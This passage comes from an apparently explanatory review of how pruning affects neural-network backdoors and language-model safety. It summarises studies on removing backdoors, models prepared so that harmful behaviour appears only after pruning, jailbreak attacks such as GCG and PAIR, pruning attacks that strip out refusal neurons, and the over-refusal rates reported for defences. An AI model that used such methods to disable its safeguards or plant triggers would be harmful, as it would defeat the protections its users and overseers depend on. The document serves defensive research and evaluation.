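Some apparent gains in clean accuracy came from poor training before the defence. For three of the 16 attacks, the benchmark's settings never lower the learning rate, which leaves the networks undertrained. For one of these attacks, WaNet, fine-pruning raised the comparison network's accuracy by 1.7 points. With the training schedule corrected, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. As in the experiments on adversarial examples and corrupted images, extra training can make pruning look beneficial.

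Newer pruning methods may close some of the gap with fine-tuning. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports results closer to those of leading fine-tuning methods, especially with little clean data, but several attacks remain hard for both approaches. Backdoors outside image classification may also be harder to isolate. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested fine-pruning and ANP on models that predict the results of actions for a planning system. Both methods weakened the backdoor without removing it. ANP had a substantial effect only after removing at least 80% of the units it could prune, which ruined normal performance.

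### Backdoors in language models

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that a language model can acquire a backdoor during pretraining, instruction tuning, or training on human feedback. The trigger can be a particular word, but it can also be a sentence structure or a writing style, which are harder to find.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger or having a clean copy of the model. They repeatedly removed the attention heads that seemed least informative, checking accuracy on validation data to avoid pruning too much. Of their six ways to choose heads, a gradient-based score worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, while reinforcement learning and an uncertainty-based score worked better against those based on style.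 This means a defender who doesn't know the kind of trigger can't know which method to use.

*ToxScreen* (2026) tests whether backdoors occupy a smaller part of a language model than its general abilities do. If so, pruning should remove the backdoor first. The experiments measure general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 0.25. The table shows results with half of the chosen parts removed. The first backdoor makes a model stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger appears, and the second changes the sentiment of its answers.

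| Backdoor | What pruning removed | Attack success, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusals | Attention heads | 21% → 10% | 0.58 → about 0.44 |
| Stops refusals | MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 0.58 → about 0.44 |
| Stops refusals | Single weights across the model | 21% → 2% | 0.58 → about 0.30 |
| Changes sentiment | Heads or MLP layers | 46% → about 26% | 0.58 → about 0.44 |

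The MLP layers are the parts of a language model that process each word separately. *ToxScreen* counts the first two rows as support for the hypothesis, but the effect is modest. The model's advantage over guessing on MMLU fell from 0.33 to about 0.19, a loss of more than 40%, while attack success fell by half to two-thirds. For the sentiment backdoor, the two losses were almost equal. Removing individual weights nearly eliminated the first backdoor but left the model close to guessing. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to carry out the attack.

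Other work suggests that attention heads do take part in some backdoors. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines heads whose attention drifts in backdoored models. On a set of film reviews, removing one type of drifting head raised accuracy on triggered text by about 22 percentage points. The experiment is meant for studying how backdoors work, not as a defence.

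### Checks after pruning a downloaded model

Pruning can also create a risk, because, as Egashira and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, warn, an attacker can prepare a language model so that harmful behaviour appears only after someone prunes it. Safety tests on the downloaded model would then miss the problem. Anyone who prunes a model from an outside source should therefore take some precautions:

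- Run the safety tests on the final model, with the same pruning method and sparsity that it will have in use. Repeat them after any later fine-tuning or compression.
- Give the original and pruned models the same ordinary and harmful requests. A new harmful behaviour needs investigation even if average performance has hardly changed.
- If the aim is to remove a backdoor, plant a harmless one with a known trigger in a separate copy and check that the chosen method removes it. Wu and Wang suggest a similar approach for choosing ANP's settings. Success with one trigger doesn't guarantee success with another, as the benchmark results for BadNets and the four harder attacks show.
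- For high-stakes uses, choose a model whose publisher and training data can be verified. Tests can reveal a backdoor, but they can't prove that a model has none.

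## Does pruning make language models refuse harmful requests more reliably?

Pruning a language model to make it smaller does not reliably make it safer. Light pruning increased refusals in some early tests, but removing half the weights usually makes jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) more successful. Pruning aimed at the weights behind harmful answers works much better. In the most detailed test, it cut a model's unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.2%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests that sounded suspicious from 22.7% to 46.0%.

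### Pruning for size

In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) pruned three 7-billion-parameter chat models using Wanda scores (a weight's size times the size of its input). They removed 10, 20 or 30% of the weights in the attention layers and did no fine-tuning. To test the models, they put 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak prompts, such as instructions to play a character without morals, and used another language model to identify the refusals.

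Llama 2 Chat refused harmful requests more often after pruning to 20% sparsity, but at 30% it refused them less often than the unpruned model. Hasan and colleagues reported an average improvement of 8.5% for this model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all, so they concluded that pruning helps only models that already have enough safety training. Their tests of general ability did not include harmless requests that sound harmful, so the extra refusals might reflect more caution overall.

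They also ran GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to make a model comply. They recomputed the string for every pruned version of Llama 2, which is the right procedure, but used only ten requests. The attack succeeded on four requests without pruning, and on five, four, zero and four requests at 10, 20, 30 and 40% sparsity. They call the result at 30% statistically significant (p = 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small samples better, gives about 0.09. 30% was also the level at which the handwritten jailbreaks worked better than before pruning.

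Also in 2024, Hong and colleagues tested compressed models on several aspects of trustworthiness. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), the effects varied considerably between aspects such as fairness, toxicity and robustness. Chhabra and Khalili note in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that quantized models, which store each weight with fewer digits, were more trustworthy than pruned ones.

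Chhabra and Khalili's own tests support the concern about pruning. They removed half the weights from two Llama models and sent each version 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, where success means the answer contained no typical refusal phrase. The suffixes are precomputed strings of characters like those GCG finds.

| Model | Pruning method | Plain request | Request with suffix |
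|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B | Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | Magnitude | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% |

Calibrating Wanda on refusals helps protect the weights that refusals depend on. The figures for magnitude pruning may overstate the danger, because a damaged model that produces nonsense also leaves out the refusal phrases.

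Chhabra and Khalili link the loss of safety to a shift in where the model's internal refusal signal arises. Pruning usually moved the signal to a different layer or word position, while quantization left it in place. But this shift alone doesn't explain the loss, because the Llama 3 version calibrated on ordinary instructions kept the signal in its original place and still lost more safety than the version in which it moved.

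The amount of pruning probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of experiments. Attention layers hold about a third of Llama 2's weights, so removing 20% of those weights removes only about 6% of the model. Chhabra and Khalili removed 50%. Hasan and colleagues had already seen the benefit disappear at higher sparsity, and Merkle and colleagues found the same for image classifiers.

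Recent work treats weakened safety as a normal risk of pruning. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), which covers models that run on local devices, says pruning damages the parts of a model that support safe behaviour. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* reports that pruning makes bias worse. Quantization has side effects too. The same paper cites tests of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased.

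### Pruning the weights behind unsafe answers

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, borrow from the lottery ticket hypothesis. They suppose that a safety-trained model still contains small subnetworks that produce harmful answers, and they try to remove those subnetworks while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Their method needs no fine-tuning:

1. Give the model a varied set of prompts and use a safety classifier to label its answers as safe or unsafe. Group similar answers and keep 32 representative ones of each kind, cut to 50 tokens (words or parts of words).
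2. Compute a Wanda score for every weight on the unsafe answers and another on the safe ones. Count only the inputs that the weight receives while the model writes its answer, and ignore the prompt.
3. Divide the unsafe score by the safe score.
4. Use these ratios to rank the model's components, which are the individual weight tables in its layers. Remove the 10% of weights with the highest ratios from the top-ranked component.
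5. Recompute the scores and repeat until about 3% of the parameters are gone.

The ratio in step 3 is

I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives an input with a norm of 6 in unsafe answers and 2 in safe ones. Its scores are 3 and 1, so its ratio is 3. A weight of 2 whose input has a norm of 4 in both kinds of answer scores 8 and 8, so its ratio is 1. The method removes the first weight, even though the second has a higher score on unsafe answers.

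The weight's size appears in both scores, so it almost cancels out of their ratio. A weight of 0.05 on the first input would also have a ratio of about 3. Unlike ordinary Wanda, this version therefore mainly finds inputs that are stronger when the model writes unsafe answers.

The simplest version, greedy pruning, always prunes the component with the highest score. Beam search instead keeps five partly pruned models at each step, tries several ways to continue from each, and compares them by

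loss on safe answers − loss on unsafe answers

A good candidate has a low loss on safe answers and a high loss on unsafe ones, so this number should be as low as possible. Si and colleagues write that they keep the candidates with the highest values, which is presumably a writing error.

### Results on Mistral-7B

The table compares beam search with other ways to make Mistral-7B safer. The unsafe rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase and that a classifier labeled unsafe. Over-refusal is the share of suspicious-sounding but harmless requests that the model refused. Another language model scored the quality of answers to ordinary questions from 1 to 10. The last two columns show how often jailbreaks succeeded. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewords a request based on the target model's answers.

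| Method | Unsafe | Over-refusal | Quality | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| Preference training | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 | – | – |
| Circuit breakers | 0.0% | 100% | 8.16 | 14.0% | 55.7% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 0.0% | 59.7% | 7.33 | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Pruning 3% in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 | – | – |
| Greedy pruning | 1.7% | 46.0% | 6.96 | – | – |
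| Beam search pruning | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 | 17.5% | 21.8% |

Preference training fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Circuit breakers fine-tune it to produce meaningless output in response to harmful requests. The safety instructions added 775 tokens to every prompt, which more than doubled the time needed to process it.

Pruning worked much better in small steps. Removing 3% of the weights in one pass ruined the quality of the answers and left many more of them unsafe. Beam search did only slightly better than greedy pruning but took 41 minutes instead of under eight.

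No method was best on every measure. With the safety instructions, the model gave fewer unsafe answers than with pruning and resisted both jailbreaks better, but it refused more harmless requests. Pruning lowered answer quality by almost a point, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal utility loss" that Si and colleagues claim.

The true unsafe rate may be higher than 1.2%. Si and colleagues used the same classifier to choose the pruning data and to grade the result, so the pruned model could still give harmful answers that the classifier tends to miss, and these would count as safe. Their list of refusal phrases also includes words such as "illegal", which can appear in a harmful answer. These problems also affect the unpruned model's figure, and they probably don't explain the whole drop from 22.8%.

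### Better judgement or more refusals?

Pruning made Mistral-7B more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, but it also made the model better at distinguishing between them. The refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2% for harmful requests and from 22.7% to 46.0% for harmless ones.

A simple model from signal detection theory helps separate the two effects. Suppose every request has an apparent level of harm, and the language model refuses requests above a threshold. The levels follow two bell curves of the same width, one for harmless requests and one further up the scale for harmful requests. The two refusal rates before pruning imply that the centres of the curves are 0.89 standard deviations apart. If pruning had only lowered the threshold until the model refused 93.2% of harmful requests, the model would also have refused about 73% of harmless ones. It actually refused 46.0%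 of them, which implies a distance of 1.59 standard deviations after pruning. This calculation is rough because the two refusal rates come from different test sets.

The balance varied between models. Each cell shows the result before and after beam search pruning.

| Model | Unsafe | Over-refusal | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
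| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B variant | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

The Llama variant, whose safety had suffered from earlier fine-tuning, improved most clearly at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, giving fewer unsafe answers while also refusing fewer harmless requests. In contrast, Gemma's unsafe rate fell by less than five points, while its over-refusal rate rose by more than 22.

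A model that refuses more may still be able to write harmful answers if someone gets past the refusal. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* by pruning Llama and Qwen models and then disabling their refusals. They removed weights that made harmful answers more likely but mattered little for ordinary ones. These weights were 0.0005 to 0.001% of all parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

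The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers even with refusals disabled. They often produced incoherent text instead of usable instructions, so pruning had damaged their ability to give harmful answers as well as made them more cautious. Removing weights chosen based on one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

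Orgad and colleagues found over-refusal too, including refusals of harmless questions about personal finance. Fine-tuning the pruned model on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that the underlying knowledge remained in the model. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, once refusals were disabled, pruning could not reduce harmful answers without a matching loss of general ability. Si and colleagues used a different pruning score, but their main results are for a version of the same model, so much of their gain may depend on refusals that an attacker could bypass.

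### Were the jailbreaks recomputed?

Si and colleagues name the original Mistral-7B as the target of their jailbreak attacks and don't say whether they recomputed the attacks on the pruned model. If they reused the original prompts, the drop in GCG's success from 53.2% to 17.5% measures resistance to a transfer attack, and a new search on the pruned model could find other strings that work. The same applies to PAIR, which uses the target's answers to improve its prompts.

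Pruned image classifiers can resist reused attacks far better than new attacks, so the jailbreak results are best treated as a lower bound on how often an attacker could succeed. The drop in unsafe answers to plain requests doesn't have this problem, because those requests weren't tailored to either model.

### Spreading refusals across more neurons

Safety behaviour can itself depend on few parameters, so careless pruning can remove it. This is a particular concern for models with published weights, because anyone can edit them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, use temporary pruning during fine-tuning to make refusals less dependent on a small group of neurons:

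1. Identify and rank the neurons that refusals depend on most, and freeze their weights.
2. Switch off the most important fifth of these neurons. Fine-tune the rest of the network to prefer safe answers to harmful ones.
3. Switch off another fifth every 200 training steps until all of them are off.
4. Switch them all back on when training ends.

The finished model has all its original neurons. Suppose it refuses when its neurons' refusal signals total at least 1, and one neuron supplies 1.2 for a harmful request. Deleting that neuron ends the refusals. If the neuron is off during training, four others might each learn to supply 0.3. With the first neuron back on, the total is 2.4, and deleting any one of the five leaves at least 1.2.

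The stronger signal can also make the model refuse harmless requests. A harmless request that used to produce a signal of 0.6 might now produce 1.2. To limit this, the training data include 850 ordinary instructions and 150 harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested four models before and after this training. The pruning attack removes neurons that support refusals, and they ran it from scratch on each defended model. The attack's score runs from 0 for refusals to 1 for detailed harmful answers, and it counts the worst answer to each request over five rounds of pruning. The next column gives the share of harmful requests the models answered when the requests were reworded in ten ways, for example by citing an expert's approval.

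| Model | Pruning attack score | Reworded harmful requests answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

The defended models remained fairly resistant to pruning in further tests. Tripling the rounds of pruning raised the attack scores on these models to between 0.25 and 0.39, still well below the original scores. The score for a second pruning attack fell from 0.84 to 0.03 on Llama-3-8B, but only from 0.89 to 0.44 on Qwen. General ability changed little, with most benchmark scores moving by less than four points. The exception was a truthfulness test, on which scores improved by 9 to 14 points.

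Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also ran a control that many pruning studies lack. They fine-tuned Gemma in the same way without switching off any neurons, which lowered the attack score from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random neurons gave 0.50, switching off all the safety neurons at once gave 0.38, and the full method gave 0.23. Extra training explains some of the improvement, but the choice of neurons and the gradual schedule together explain more.

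The evidence on ordinary jailbreaks is weaker because the rewordings were not adapted to the defended models. The over-refusal results may also be too favourable, because the 100 test requests came from the same collection as the 150 harmless training examples. With only 100 requests, each percentage point is a single request. The choice of test can also change such results greatly. Circuit breakers made Mistral-7B refuse every suspicious-sounding request in Si and colleagues' experiment, but Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found only 4% over-refusal when they tested them on a version of Llama-3-8B whose training data included the harmless test requests.

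*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea but switches the neurons off only while the model trains on harmful requests. For ordinary requests, the whole network runs and learns to match the original model's answers. Across ten models, a pruning attack recomputed after training succeeded on 1 to 44 of 313 harmful requests, compared with 80 to 279 before training. An attacker could still fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, which neither defence is designed to prevent.

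Removing parts of the method shows why it needs both kinds of training. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attack succeeded on 220 requests when no neurons were turned off during training, 209 when random ones were, and two with the full method. Without the training on ordinary answers, the attack never succeeded, but the model used refusal phrases in its answers to 73 of 100 school maths problems, compared with none under the full method. Ying and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where over-refusal is much more likely than in maths.
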